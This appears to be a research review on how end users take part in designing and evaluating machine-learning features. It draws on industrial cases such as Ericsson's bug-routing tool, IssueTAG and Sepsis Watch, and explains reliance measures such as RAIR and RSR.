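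Some participants trusted the predictions more than the company behind them. One liked the idea of the app but did not record everything she could, because she was unsure where such sensitive data would go. The missing entries probably make the predictions less accurate for her. An explanation of how the model works would not address her concern, but a clear statement about who receives the data might, if she believed it.

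The interviews lasted 24 minutes on average. Several participants had studied AI or interaction design, so they were probably better at spotting AI than most users. Zhou and colleagues also tracked their own moods with such apps for eight weeks, which gave them a closer look at daily use but added only four people.

*A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020) used app reviews and an online survey to find out what bothers users of everyday products. Users wanted explanations, but more often they wanted more control. They also wanted to try different settings and see how the results changed. For Facebook's news feed, for example, they suggested a choice between chronological posts and posts selected by the algorithm. This would let users who object to the ranking avoid it without leaving the product, and let others see what the ranking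 adds.

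## How can users take part in building a feature, and how often do they?

Before anyone designs an interface, end users can help decide what the feature will predict, which data it will use, and which mistakes are tolerable. Surveys suggest, however, that companies mostly ask users to test a product whose purpose management has already set.

### Where users can take part

| Point | What the developer learns | What the user gains |
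|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Which predictions would change what people do | A feature that helps with work they really have |
| Saying which errors cost most | How to balance false alarms against misses | Fewer of the mistakes that hurt them |
| Labelling data | What the records mean and where people disagree | A say in what counts as a right answer |
| Choosing input variables | Which data are unreliable or arrive too late | Outputs that refer to things they recognise |
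| Setting the confidence threshold | How much risk the people who deal with errors will accept | Control over when the product acts by itself |
| Trying the feature in suggestion-only mode | How often the model is wrong on live cases | Experience of its errors before they do harm |
| Reporting errors after release | New kinds of cases and changes in the data | A way to get errors fixed |

An account manager might tell developers that a list of customers likely to cancel this month is useless, because most of them have already signed with a competitor. Developers could not learn this from the company's records alone. A forecast three months ahead would be less accurate but would leave time to act.

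Few users can say what precision or recall they want, but most can compare two mistakes. Suppose managers consider missing a customer who leaves ten times as bad as making a wasted phone call, and that a call would keep the customer. If the probability of leaving is p, the expected harm is 10 × p from skipping the call and 1 × (1 − p) from making it. Calling is better whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A developer who had not asked the managers might have set the threshold at 50%. Designers also need to see such trade-offs, and *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) examines how to show them that improving a model on one objective can make it worse on another.

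Labelling makes people settle definitions, such as whether a customer who moves to the free version has cancelled. When two managers answer differently, the model learns a mixture of both answers. With generative features, labelling often means scoring texts. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a chatbot project in which experts on teaching helped design scoring guides and reviewed the outputs.

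Users also know how the data was produced. Suppose a model predicts which customers will leave, and its strongest input variable is whether the retention team has phoned the customer. A manager could point out that the team phones only customers who have already said they are leaving. Such a model would do very well on past records but be no use for early warnings.

In suggestion-only mode, the feature runs on real cases but people make every decision, so developers can compare its outputs with the users' choices and with what happened later. Users who see the suggestion first may go along with it, so they should record their own answer beforehand in at least some cases.

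After a feature is released, users need a reason to think that reporting errors is worth the trouble. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 13 eBay buyers and sellers. Some immediately saw that feedback could improve the models, while others doubted that product teams would read it. After trying a prototype that seemed specific to generative AI, participants were more confident that the company would listen. That confidence came from the tool's design and would probably fade if many reports went unanswered.

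*A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) covered 87 studies of software projects and found no convincing evidence that user involvement works best at any particular stage.

### Being asked, working together and deciding

Users can have more or less influence at each point. Three degrees are enough for most purposes:

- Being asked: developers interview the account managers about a draft list and then decide alone what to change.
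- Working together: a few managers join the team, label records and try each version with the data scientists.
- Power to decide: the managers set the cut-off themselves, or can refuse the release.

When users object, developers who have only asked for opinions can carry on anyway, but managers with the power to decide can stop them. The degree of involvement can also vary within one project, for instance if managers set the confidence threshold but had no say in choosing the problem.

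Researchers use scales to describe how much users take part. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) distinguishes four modes, from consulting people to giving them ownership, but does not assume that every project should aim for ownership. An older scale by Ives and Olson, which Bano and Zowghi reproduce, has six steps. Near the bottom is symbolic involvement, where developers ask for users' input and ignore it. At the top, users may pay for the development from their own budget, which gives them direct control.

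### What machine learning makes harder

Users and developers of ordinary software can agree in advance on what it should do and later check that it does. For a learned function, they would have to agree on something like "70% of the customers marked as likely to leave really leave", which no developer can promise before training a model on the data. *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (2024) names this uncertainty about a model's capability as one of two difficulties in designing with AI. The other is the complexity of the outputs, since a generated text can go wrong in far more ways than a list of contracts.

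Mock-ups are therefore less useful. Designers often test an idea with a "Wizard of Oz" prototype, in which a person secretly plays the part of the software. According to *fAIlureNotes* (2023), such prototypes can give too optimistic a picture and often lack realistic errors. For example, a person standing in for the cancellation tool will not list a customer who renewed the day before. Users may approve the mock-up and then reject the product over mistakes they never saw in the test. A rough early model run on the users' own past cases is a more useful preview because it shows them such mistakes.

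Users' corrections can also become training data, but if developers treat every uncorrected output as right, the next model can learn the old one's mistakes without anyone noticing. Suppose a tool routes 100 bug reports and sends 20 to the wrong team, and users correct only 8 of those. The next model then trains on 88 correct labels and 12 wrong ones. Users who skim the outputs help preserve these mistakes, and may not know that they are contributing training data. The people interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) counted contributing data as a form of participation, but it is a weak form if the contributors never learn what their data changed.

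### How often companies involve users

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official guidance with what companies do. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, such as the OECD and the UN. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, most of whom answered about one specific system, and interviewed ten of the 130.

Of the practitioners, 58% had involved typical end users and 23% outside experts in the subject. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually come after the main decisions. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement happened late. None of them had worked out the system's objectives with its future users. Nearly all described objectives that came from their own management or a customer's, and only three had used outside opinions to check whether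 an objective was worth pursuing.

Guidance and practice differ most on giving power to the people a system affects. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involvement partly because it can shift decisions towards these people, but only 11% of practitioners gave this reason. They more often wanted to understand people's needs (58%) or make the system more usable (48%). Practitioners also rarely involved affected people who were not users. For example, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public.

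This is less of a problem for adoption than it looks, because companies involve end users more than any other group. The bigger problem is timing. Companies can still fix a confusing button after a usability test, but by then it is usually too late to change a prediction that nobody needs.

The true share may be below 58%. Kallina and colleagues named the topic when recruiting participants, which probably attracted people who care about it, and 99 of the 130 came from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Most were men in the UK. The 58% also covers everything from a single test session to months of joint work.

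Teams that build on language models have a particular reason to involve users. According to *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 practitioners, these teams must judge qualities of the output that depend on context and are often hard to define. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies from one start-up accelerator. Three relied entirely on users' feedback after release to find out how well their product worked, and 17 had little confidence that a new version was better than the last. Leaving evaluation to users after release makes them testers but hardly involves them in building the product.

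Even designers, who represent users during development, often join machine-learning projects late. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* cites a survey by Dove and others in which designers typically joined after colleagues had chosen the functions and the algorithm.

### What research on ordinary software found

Researchers have studied user involvement in information systems since the 1960s. They often distinguish participation, which is what users do in a project, from involvement, which is how important and relevant the system feels to them. User involvement in the sense of taking part is what they call participation.

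In early reviews, user involvement had a positive effect on a system's success in only 36% of 22 studies (Ives and Olson) and 37% of 19 later ones (Cavaye). Bano and Zowghi report more favourable results, but their counts differ between the abstract (52 positive, 12 negative and 23 uncertain studies) and the main text (59, 7 and 21). Abelein and Paech (2013), in *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, found that 132 of 146 links were positive, but this total includes links between other factors, such as management support and success. Of the 50 studies that linked the development process, including user participation, to success, 47 were positive. These reviews share many of the same studies, so their findings are not independent.

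In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008), Jun He and William King combined 82 studies and called user participation in development "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It improved users' attitudes and behaviour more than productivity. This is a mixed result for machine-learning features, because involvement that improves users' opinion of a tool more than the tool itself can lead them to rely on it too much. A trial in suggestion-only mode carries less of this risk because users also see the tool's errors.

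*Don't underestimate the problems of user centredness in software development projects* (Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues, 1996) followed 29 commercial projects and found that those with a user representative on the team had more difficulties and less overall success. *User Participation in Software Development Projects* studied 117 projects at one large manufacturer. In maintenance projects, both users and developers were most satisfied when participation was moderate, about 19 workdays of users' time on an average project, and less satisfied at about 75. In new projects, developers were more satisfied the more users took part. Users appeared to become less satisfied, perhaps because their expectations rose, but that trend was not statistically significant.

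### Why the correlation may run both ways

Most of this evidence is correlational, and success can lead to involvement as well as result from it. Employees who like a finished system may remember having had more influence on it than they did, or may find it more relevant to them. Abelein and Paech found three studies that tested the link from success to users' attitudes and similar factors, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.93. This reverse effect may help explain why success is strongly related to how involved users feel but only moderately to what they do, according to *A Critical Evaluation of User Participation Research* (Mao and Markus, 2004).

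A third factor can also raise both user involvement and project success. In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, user involvement has no effect on success, and half the projects have strong management support. With support, 80% succeed and 40 of the 50 involve users. Without it, 40% succeed and 10 of the 50 involve users. Among the 50 projects that involve users, 32 + 4 = 36 succeed, or 72%, compared with 8 + 16 = 24 of the others, or 48%. A survey would show a gap of 24 percentage points that user involvement did not cause. A third factor can also hide a benefit, if managers involve users mainly when a project is already in trouble.

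Only an experiment can separate these possibilities, and the best-known one should carry no weight without independent confirmation. Hunton and Beeler (1997), in *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development*, reported that the attitudes and performance of 516 clerks improved most when they had real influence on a new accounting application, and that a voice without influence improved attitudes but not performance. According to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, Bentley University, which hired Hunton after this experiment, found him guilty of misconduct in 2014, and journals have retracted 37 of his papers.

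### Cost, volunteers and participation for show

Participation takes time, mostly from people who have another job to do. In the manufacturer's new projects, moderate participation took an average of 28 workdays of users' time and heavy participation took 105. Few teams need that much. Asking users which errors matter most may take an hour, and having them label a few hundred records may take a day or two. Involvement can also save money by preventing expensive functions that nobody needs, according to research cited by Abelein and Paech. However, the project gets the savings while the users' departments lose staff time, so somebody has to agree to release the users from other work.

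Volunteers are rarely typical users. They probably like new tools, and they may accept a confidence threshold that their colleagues would find reckless. Selection can also be deliberate, and Mao and Markus describe research in which it was a way to control the outcome. A team can reduce the problem by inviting people who ignore or override the current tool, and by comparing the volunteers' preferences with usage records from everyone else. Leaving users out would not solve it, because developers are even less typical of the people who will work with the feature.

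The most serious objection is that participation is often for show. *Power to the People?* (2022) quotes a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" and ends with "they profit". One of Kallina's interviewees described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want" from users. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that participation usually takes the use of AI for granted, so people can improve a system but not question whether it should exist.

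Companies can address part of this by telling users beforehand which decisions they can change, and afterwards what their input changed. Asking users and then ignoring their answers may be worse than not asking, since one study in Bano and Zowghi's review found that it damages their attitude to the system. The point about taking AI for granted is harder to address, because a company that has paid for a model rarely wants to hear that its staff would rather not have it. A trial in suggestion-only mode is an easy time to ask them, provided that management is willing to drop the feature if they say no.

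## What do industrial cases show about involving users?

In the published industrial cases, users improved a tool mostly by deciding where it should act and changing the work around it, and less often by correcting the model. Their involvement probably helped bring the tools into daily use, but the cases can't show how much it helped, because each company made other changes around the same time.

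### Ericsson's year of suggestions

A trial in which Ericsson's bug-routing tool only made suggestions nearly ended the project. Borg and colleagues followed the tool from the first research in 2011 to daily use a decade later. It was meant to relieve the coordinators, a small group of very senior engineers who decided which part of the organisation should handle each new bug report. Ericsson's 4G and 5G products consist of more than 20 modules, from applications to radio hardware, and the largest has over 1,000 engineers. Few people know all the modules well enough to route a report, and the coordinators had become a bottleneck.

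Researchers built and tested prototypes until 2016, and in 2017 Ericsson asked a developer to turn them into a product. The first estimate was two weeks, and the budget was two months. The tool then began adding a note to every new report, listing the modules most likely to solve the problem. It listed enough modules to bring the model's combined confidence above 80%, which meant one module in clear cases and three or more in unclear ones.

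For about a year, the coordinators kept making the decisions while the developers checked the notes against what happened to each report. The tool was right about 50% of the time, compared with 75–78% for the manual process. In the summer of 2018, a line manager gave the team until November to reach 70%. The tool reached about 65%, and Ericsson put the project on hold.

The project survived because the developers had learned from the trial that the tool did much better for one module than for the others, and that its predictions were more often right when the model was more confident. At a two-day workshop at the end of 2018, the developers and representatives of that module agreed to stop trying to route everything and to introduce the confidence threshold that the tool still uses.

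Ericsson also replaced the complex models of the research phase with logistic regression, which adds up weighted input variables such as the words in a report and the site that sent it. The simpler model was easier to maintain and almost as accurate.

### A champion and a choice of thresholds

A project manager in the first module became what researchers on tool adoption call a champion, an insider who promotes a new tool. His module took in the developers when their funding was uncertain, and he told them he could cope with two or three wrong routes. He also knew whom to ask elsewhere in the company and suggested which modules should come next.

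The tool made its first automatic assignment on 10 April 2019. It covered three modules at first and all 4G and 5G modules by the end of the year. It now routes about 30% of incoming reports automatically and sends 75% of these to the right module.

Module teams could choose their own confidence thresholds. Several wanted the model to be 98% or 99% sure before the tool sent them anything. One manager asked for 50%, which surprised her colleagues. Her module was near the top of the product, and coordinators tended to send it whatever they were unsure about, so a report with even odds would probably have reached her anyway. She could accept a low threshold because she had less to lose, and it didn't mean that she trusted the tool more than the others did. At her request, the developers also added an email alert for reports that the tool was moderately confident belonged to her module, so that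 her staff could look at them before the morning meeting.

They deliberately left explanations out of the notes. They made a browser plug-in that lists the words and other input variables behind a prediction, and used it when a team complained. According to one developer, there was usually a plausible reason, and showing the list settled the argument. Two interviewees said they did not want such details. No interviewee considered the lack of explanations a major problem, although most remembered routes that had seemed strange. However, a plausible list may also make a wrong prediction more convincing, as in some of the experiments on explanations.

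### The module that objected

Most of the resistance came from the team for a large module close to the hardware, which at first opted out of automatic routing. Its maintenance leader said that passing on a misrouted report was very costly, and that reports tended to stay wherever they landed first. Engineers on the team sent angry emails and once rejected a report because no human coordinator had sent it. The developers replied with statistics comparing manual and automatic accuracy. Even the champion saw the problem with errors that no person had made, saying "You just cannot fight a machine."

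The right to opt out was limited. The developers thought a permanent exemption for this module would set a bad example, and the tool now covers it too, though it routes a smaller share of the module's reports (below 20% on average).

The objection also had a technical basis. The model had learned from records of which module closed each past report, which is often not the module that should look at it first. Engineers on the upper layers normally investigate a fault, narrow it down and pass it on with their notes. When the tool sent such a report straight to the bottom layer, the route counted as correct, but the engineers there lacked the analysis they needed. The 75% accuracy therefore includes some routes that users had good reason to complain about. Asking these engineers, before training the model, what counted as a correct route might have revealed this in 2017. Borg and colleagues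 suggest training a future version to predict the module that should start the investigation.

The maintenance leader wanted the engineers who look through new reports every morning to comment on them before the tool made a prediction, and he wanted the model to use their comments. He saw this partly as a matter of respect for their work.

### When does automatic routing pay?

The figures from Ericsson allow a rough calculation of who gains. Routing a report by hand takes three senior engineers about two minutes each, or 0.1 hours of work. The manager with the 50% threshold estimated that each wrong route costs 5 to 10 hours. With 5 hours per wrong route, and coordinators who are right 75% of the time, the expected cost of a report is

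by hand: 0.1 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.35 hours

automatically: (1 − a) × 5 hours

where a is the tool's accuracy. The two are equal when a = 0.73. More generally, the break-even accuracy is m − r/w, where m is the accuracy of manual routing, r is the time it takes and w is the cost of a wrong route. A tool can be slightly less accurate than the coordinators and still save work, because it saves their six minutes.

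The table shows the effect on 100 reports, compared with manual routing.

| Tool's accuracy | Coordinators' time | Work caused by wrong routes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours less | 125 hours more | 115 hours lost |
| 73% | 10 hours less | 10 hours more | Break-even |
| 74% | 10 hours less | 5 hours more | 5 hours saved |
| 75% | 10 hours less | No change | 10 hours saved |
| 80% | 10 hours less | 25 hours less | 35 hours saved |

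A team that only receives misrouted reports gets none of the ten hours that coordinators save, so it gains only if the tool is more than 75% accurate. At 74%, the company saves time but the team loses time, so the team's objections are reasonable. For the module close to the hardware, the tool's accuracy has ranged from 65% to 85% since the summer of 2020, so its team may well have lost time in some months.

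The result depends heavily on how accurate the coordinators are. If they are right 78% of the time, the tool must be right 76% of the time to break even, so a tool at 75% falls slightly short. The reports that the tool routes automatically are probably the easier ones. If coordinators would have routed 85% of those correctly, the tool would need 83% accuracy to break even.

The calculation also leaves out the reduction in waiting time, which several interviewees considered the main benefit. The tool routed one report from North America at 4 a.m. Central European Time, and engineers in Asia started work on it within an hour. Without the tool, the report would probably have waited for the coordinators' morning meeting in Sweden, and the Asian team would have seen it a working day later.

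Borg and colleagues estimate that Ericsson resolves automatically routed reports about 21% faster than those routed by people. They could not switch the tool off for a random set of teams, so they compared the two groups of reports and adjusted for the model's uncertainty. But the tool handles the reports with low uncertainty and people handle most of the rest, so few reports in the two groups are comparable. The adjustment also doesn't account for differences between modules. Teams that accept low thresholds for their modules may simply fix bugs faster.

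### Coordinators who did not know

The researchers interviewed nine people two and a half years after automatic routing began. Only one of the three coordinators among them knew that the tool assigned reports by itself. The maintenance leader who objected strongly had attended a single one-hour presentation and was also wrong about when the tool acts.

This is partly a sign of success. The tool needed no effort from the coordinators, and their list of reports got shorter. One of them said that the modules now hated them less, since some of the blame fell on the tool. But people who don't know that a tool is acting can't watch for its mistakes. Another interviewee said that coordinators no longer saw the heading of every report, so they had a poorer overview of which customers were having problems.

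The developers also noticed that module teams had started writing more comments on new reports, often to explain why the tool was wrong. Discussions that used to happen in private chats, if at all, moved into the bug-tracking system, where others could read them.

### A Turkish bank where nobody objected

*Automated Issue Assignment* (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2021) describes a similar tool that was introduced without objections. IsBank, the largest private bank in Turkey, receives about 350 reports of software problems a day. Help-desk clerks used to assign each report to one of about 50 development teams at the bank's subsidiary Softtech, using spreadsheets that matched keywords to teams. Since 12 January 2018, a tool called IssueTAG has made every assignment, however low its confidence, and the clerks can't change its choice. IssueTAG had made 301,752 assignments by November 2021, according to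 *Using Screenshot Attachments in Issue Reports for Triaging* (2023).

IssueTAG was slightly less accurate than the clerks (83.1% compared with 86.4%), but the average time to close a report fell from 3.26 to 2.61 days. The bank had less to gain from automation than Ericsson because a clerk needed only about 30 seconds per report. For every 100 reports, the tool saved 50 minutes of clerks' time and made 3.3 more errors, so it reduced total work only if each error added less than about 15 minutes. If each error had added 5 hours, as at Ericsson, the tool would clearly have increased total work.

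A change in the process probably reduced the time lost to each misrouted report. Teams used to return these reports to the help desk, and some went back and forth several times. The developers had noticed that when the tool chose the wrong team, that team's work was usually related to the right team's. In meetings with the help desk, the support staff and the development teams, they suggested that a team that received a report by mistake should pass it on directly. The help desk's managers proposed that clerks should no longer be able to change assignments. Everyone accepted both ideas. Softtech introduced them together with the tool, so the shorter times could be due to the tool or to the process changes.

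Aktas and Yilmaz think nobody objected because everyone expected to benefit and nobody felt threatened. The clerks had good reason to be pleased, because their accuracy fell from 88.9% to 81.9% when the bank moved part of its core system to new technology and responsibilities changed, and they needed about two and a half months to recover. Wrong assignments also caused friction with the support staff. At Ericsson, by contrast, the module team that complained most had no routing work to give up. Borg and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Ericsson's size and the complexity of its products.

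Shortly after the launch, users at the bank phoned to ask why certain reports had been assigned to them, especially when the assignment was wrong. The developers had not expected this and then built a way to explain assignments. Later, 14 of the 30 support staff volunteered for a survey. Eleven found the tool useful, and eleven found its assignments trustworthy. The help-desk clerks, who had given up the task of assigning reports, were left out of the survey because they neither used the assignments nor controlled them, so they could not give their views on the change.

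### Staff who knew what the model had missed

At a large telecommunications vendor in Sweden, staff had more influence on the model itself. Researchers built a tool there to predict whether a new bug report is invalid, meaning it describes something that is not a fault. Between 13% and 18% of reports on three products were invalid. In group meetings, staff preferred a simple model to a more accurate but complex one, and insisted that marking a real fault as invalid was the more serious error. The researchers proposed accepting a prediction of "invalid" only if the model was at least 90% confident, and staff agreed. Staff also asked for explanations, but the researchers tested these with only one engineer, who rated six of nine examples as helpful.

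One product team then tried the tool on 153 new reports. It judged 110 of them correctly (72%), a lower rate than on old data. More than 20 people had begun reporting faults in this product for the first time, and the model treated them as if they had never submitted a valid report. Many were experienced employees who were new only to the product. Staff and researchers agreed to give such people a middle value instead of zero, and accuracy rose to 82%.

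This is good evidence that users can know things about the data that developers miss, but weaker evidence that the tool was ready for use. Of the 153 reports, 130 were valid, so a program that labelled every report valid would have been right 85% of the time. The published figures imply that, before the correction, the tool marked 48 reports as invalid, only 14 of which were actually invalid.

### Ericsson Montréal: a year of feedback without usage figures

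Another Ericsson project, in Montréal, involved users from the start. *From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption* (Shahedi, Khouzam and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for analysing traces, which are detailed records of what a running system does. The tool looks for unusual behaviour and memory leaks, and predicts when a system will run out of capacity. Between May 2024 and April 2025, about 25–30 practitioners followed its development through regular presentations, monthly meetings and informal talks.

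The developers concluded that engineers avoided such tools because they often could not interpret the traces they collected, the tools did not fit their way of working, and they did not trust results they could not check. At first, the developers had assumed that the tools were too complex and not automated enough. Engineers wanted a tool to "tell me what's wrong and what to do about it". Early prototypes that emphasised the algorithms got a lukewarm response, but versions that described the problem in familiar terms and suggested a remedy did much better.

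Shahedi and colleagues also surveyed 40 practitioners and researchers from several organisations.

| Answer | Share of 40 respondents |
|---|---|
| Quality and trust in results matter for adoption | 77.5% |
| Learning curve and required expertise matter | 75.0% |
| Integration with existing tools matters | 55.0% |
| Prefer semi-automatic analysis with user control | 67.5% |
| Prefer fully automatic analysis | 20.0% |
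| Likely or very likely to try the tool | 85.0% |

The survey did not compare explainable analysis with opaque algorithms, so these answers do not confirm the paper's claim that explainable analysis wins more trust and adoption. Someone who puts quality and trust first may want an explanation, or may only want the tool to be right. The respondents were also recruited through the developers' networks and seem to have viewed the tool favorably, since all 40 rated automated preprocessing, interactive charts and two other functions at 4 or 5 out of 5.

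Company policies kept the researchers from collecting comprehensive usage figures, so the paper can show that practitioners preferred the later versions but not how many kept using them. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, accepted the tool as an official project, which is some evidence of its quality but little evidence of adoption.

Coordinators were satisfied with a routing tool that needed no attention, while engineers preferred semi-automatic analysis. The difference in their tasks seems to explain this. Coordinators are glad to be rid of a routine decision, but an engineer who diagnoses a slow system has to act on the diagnosis and may have to defend it.

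### Sepsis Watch: clinicians choose the problem

Clinicians had a say in Sepsis Watch from the beginning, because a group of front-line physicians at Duke University's health system in North Carolina proposed it in 2016. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), written by people who helped to develop and evaluate the tool, attributes staff scepticism to an earlier sepsis alert. That alert had popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications.

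The project spent its first year building the team, studying the hospital's data and starting to design the workflow. Clinicians said most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up, not from missed diagnoses. Most of the software therefore tracks whether a patient receives each step of the recommended treatment, and prediction is only one part of it. The clinicians also chose to start in the emergency department, where over 40% of the hospital's sepsis cases appeared.

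They also proposed the workflow. A specialised group of nurses watches the list of patients on an iPad and phones the responsible doctor about anyone at high risk, and the doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment. Clinical experts reviewed patient records to help set the threshold for "high risk" at a score of 60%. Only about one in five patients marked at that threshold has or develops sepsis. Doctors might soon have ignored pop-ups with that many false alarms, but the nurses can screen the list before phoning them.

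The system ran silently for three months before the launch. Its first four users were clinicians who had helped design it and could later train others. Trusted colleagues may have reassured the rest of the staff, as they did at Tapestry. The team then introduced it to a small group of nurses, trained them one to one and changed parts of the workflow after a month. A committee of nursing, medical and IT staff met monthly, and the team had discussed switching the system off if care did not improve.

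Sepsis Watch shows scores without explanations. Its developers did not consider explanations a priority, because hospitals are expected to treat sepsis in a standard way whatever its cause, and experts often disagree about who has it. Staff received a one-page sheet modelled on a medicine label. It describes the model's purpose and test results, warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, and states that the scores come without explanations. Nurses and doctors can check a score against the patient's condition and the measurements shown beside it.

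Involving some users did not keep all users informed. Emergency department doctors got phone calls about a system they never saw, and many did not know about it in the first few weeks. Observations suggest that staff trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later.

Sendak and colleagues base their account on their own experience, 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an independently funded anthropologist. It shows that clinicians will work with a model that gives no reasons, at least when they have shaped its use and can examine the patient themselves. Nobody tried adding explanations, so the account can't show whether they would have made a difference. The paper appeared before the results of the registered trial meant to measure the effect on patients.

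### Uganda: users who supply the data

In a Ugandan project, farmers helped to produce the information. *Crowdsourcing real-time viral disease and pest information* (2019) describes a system through which farmers and experts use smartphones to report diseases and pests of cassava, an important food crop. Experts from the national agricultural organisation survey the crop only once a year, too rarely to stop an outbreak, but farmers near the fields can report problems between surveys. *Mobile community sensing with smallholder farmers in a developing nation* (2019) covers a larger pilot.

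Involvement has a different purpose here because this system would be empty without contributors, whereas a company can install a routing tool without asking anyone. The project's emphasis on communicating with early adopters is useful for anyone who depends on volunteers for data, but we can learn much less from it about whether people will trust a model's predictions.

### What else changed at the same time

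Most published cases are successes, and Ericsson's nearly failed. The company put its tool on hold in November 2018, after the developers had already involved the coordinators. If it had cancelled the tool instead, there would have been no adoption to study. Other companies may have involved their users just as carefully and then dropped their tools without writing about it.

The authors also have a stake in the results. At Ericsson, the tool's two main developers were both interviewees and co-authors, and one of the two researchers who analysed the interviews had supported its development. The paper still reports criticism of the tool at length, which makes its favourable findings more credible. Softtech's account comes partly from the company, and the people who built the Montréal tool wrote the paper about it.

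Even with impartial authors, it would be hard to separate the effect of involvement from everything else.

| Case | What users influenced | What else changed | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, bug routing | Thresholds, the order of modules, email alerts | Higher accuracy, automatic action only in clear cases | Automatic routes, speed, nine interviews |
| IssueTAG | Who passes on a wrong report | Automatic assignment of every report | Speed, a survey of 14 volunteers |
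| Swedish vendor | The type of model, the error to avoid, one input variable | Explanations, a better screen layout | 153 predictions, staff feedback |
| Ericsson Montréal | The way the tool presents results | New kinds of analysis | Feedback and opinions |
| Sepsis Watch | The problem, the workflow, the threshold | Training, a new role for nurses, monthly reviews | Interviews and observation |

At Ericsson, engineers' trust in the tool grew over the same years as its accuracy, so they may have come to trust it because they had a say in it, because it improved, or because they got used to it. The first modules were also those where the tool worked well and managers were willing, so a smooth start there is weak evidence of how teams on other modules would have reacted.

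Ericsson had more than 20 modules, so it could have randomly chosen when each of the later ones started, which would have given a fairer estimate of the time saved. To measure the effect of involving users, it would also have had to vary their involvement, for example by letting users in some modules choose their thresholds and giving the rest a fixed one. The users without a choice would probably have found out and complained, which would have affected the result.

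## How can a team tell whether users trust a feature too little or too much?

The best evidence comes from cases in which the user and the feature disagree. A team can count how often users switch to the feature's answer when that answer is right, and how often they switch when it is wrong. Many users both reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones. Usage figures, adherence and trust ratings are easier to collect but don't distinguish between these errors.

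### Usage, adherence and questionnaires

Usage figures are most informative when a team follows the same people over time. Suppose 80 of 100 account managers open the list of customers likely to cancel in its first week, and only 25 of them still do in week 20. If the company has since hired 50 more managers and 40 of them open the list, the weekly total has fallen only from 80 to 65, even though 55 of the original users have stopped. Counting the two groups separately reveals the full loss.

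Early figures can also mislead, because reliance can change. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), cite research on judges in Kentucky and Virginia who saw a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges often overrode recommendations to release, and relied on the scores less and less. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time, so a team's own records may be its only evidence of such changes.

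Asking users how many of the last 20 outputs were right is more useful than asking them to rate their trust out of 7, because the team can compare the answer with the true number. If users say 18 and the true number is 15, they overestimate the feature's accuracy. Users may find the question hard, though. Green and Chen asked paid online participants to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would repay their loans. The participants could not judge the accuracy of the model or of their own predictions, and did not adjust their reliance to how well the model performed.

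### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose users answer 100 yes-or-no questions, then see a model's answer to each and may change their own. On their own, users are right in 70 cases and the model in 80. Both are right in 60 cases, only the model in 20, only the user in 10, and neither in 10. Switching to the model's answer can therefore help or hurt users only in the 30 cases where the answers differ.

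At first, users switch to the model's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 5 of the 10 where it is wrong. They end up with 60 + 12 + 5 = 77 correct answers. The team then tries two new designs, one that makes users switch more often whether or not the model is right, and one that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

| | At first | More switching | Better discrimination |
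|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when only the model is right (20 cases) | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Switches when only the user is right (10 cases) | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Correct final answers | 77 | 79 | 86 |
| Final answers that agree with the model | 87 | 97 | 90 |
| Share of disagreements in which users switch | 57% | 90% | 67% |

The second column has the highest agreement with the model but seven fewer correct answers than the third. Accuracy is also an incomplete guide, because it rises with either design. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note that accuracy can improve because users accept correct advice more often or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and the total doesn't show which.

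Researchers therefore use two separate shares. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which users switch when only the model is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which they keep their answer when only they are right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. In the example,

correct answers = 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

A team can measure how often users switch to the AI's advice when their own first answer was wrong and the AI is right (relative AI reliance, or RAIR), and how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI is wrong (relative self-reliance, or RSR). Users who under-rely on the AI have a low RAIR, and those who over-rely on it have a low RSR. For example, users with a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 50% do both. If they switch to the AI's advice more often, whether or not it is right, their RAIR might rise to 90% while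 their RSR falls to 10%. If they instead get better at telling good advice from bad, the rates might rise to 90% and 80%.

They also do worse than the model alone, which gets 80 right. If users switched equally often whether the model was right or wrong, they could reach 80 at most, by switching every time. They can get more right, up to 90, only by distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, people sometimes override a more accurate system because they feel responsible for the decision and want to contribute to it. Telling such people that the model is good may have little effect, but showing them which outputs need their attention gives them a way to contribute.

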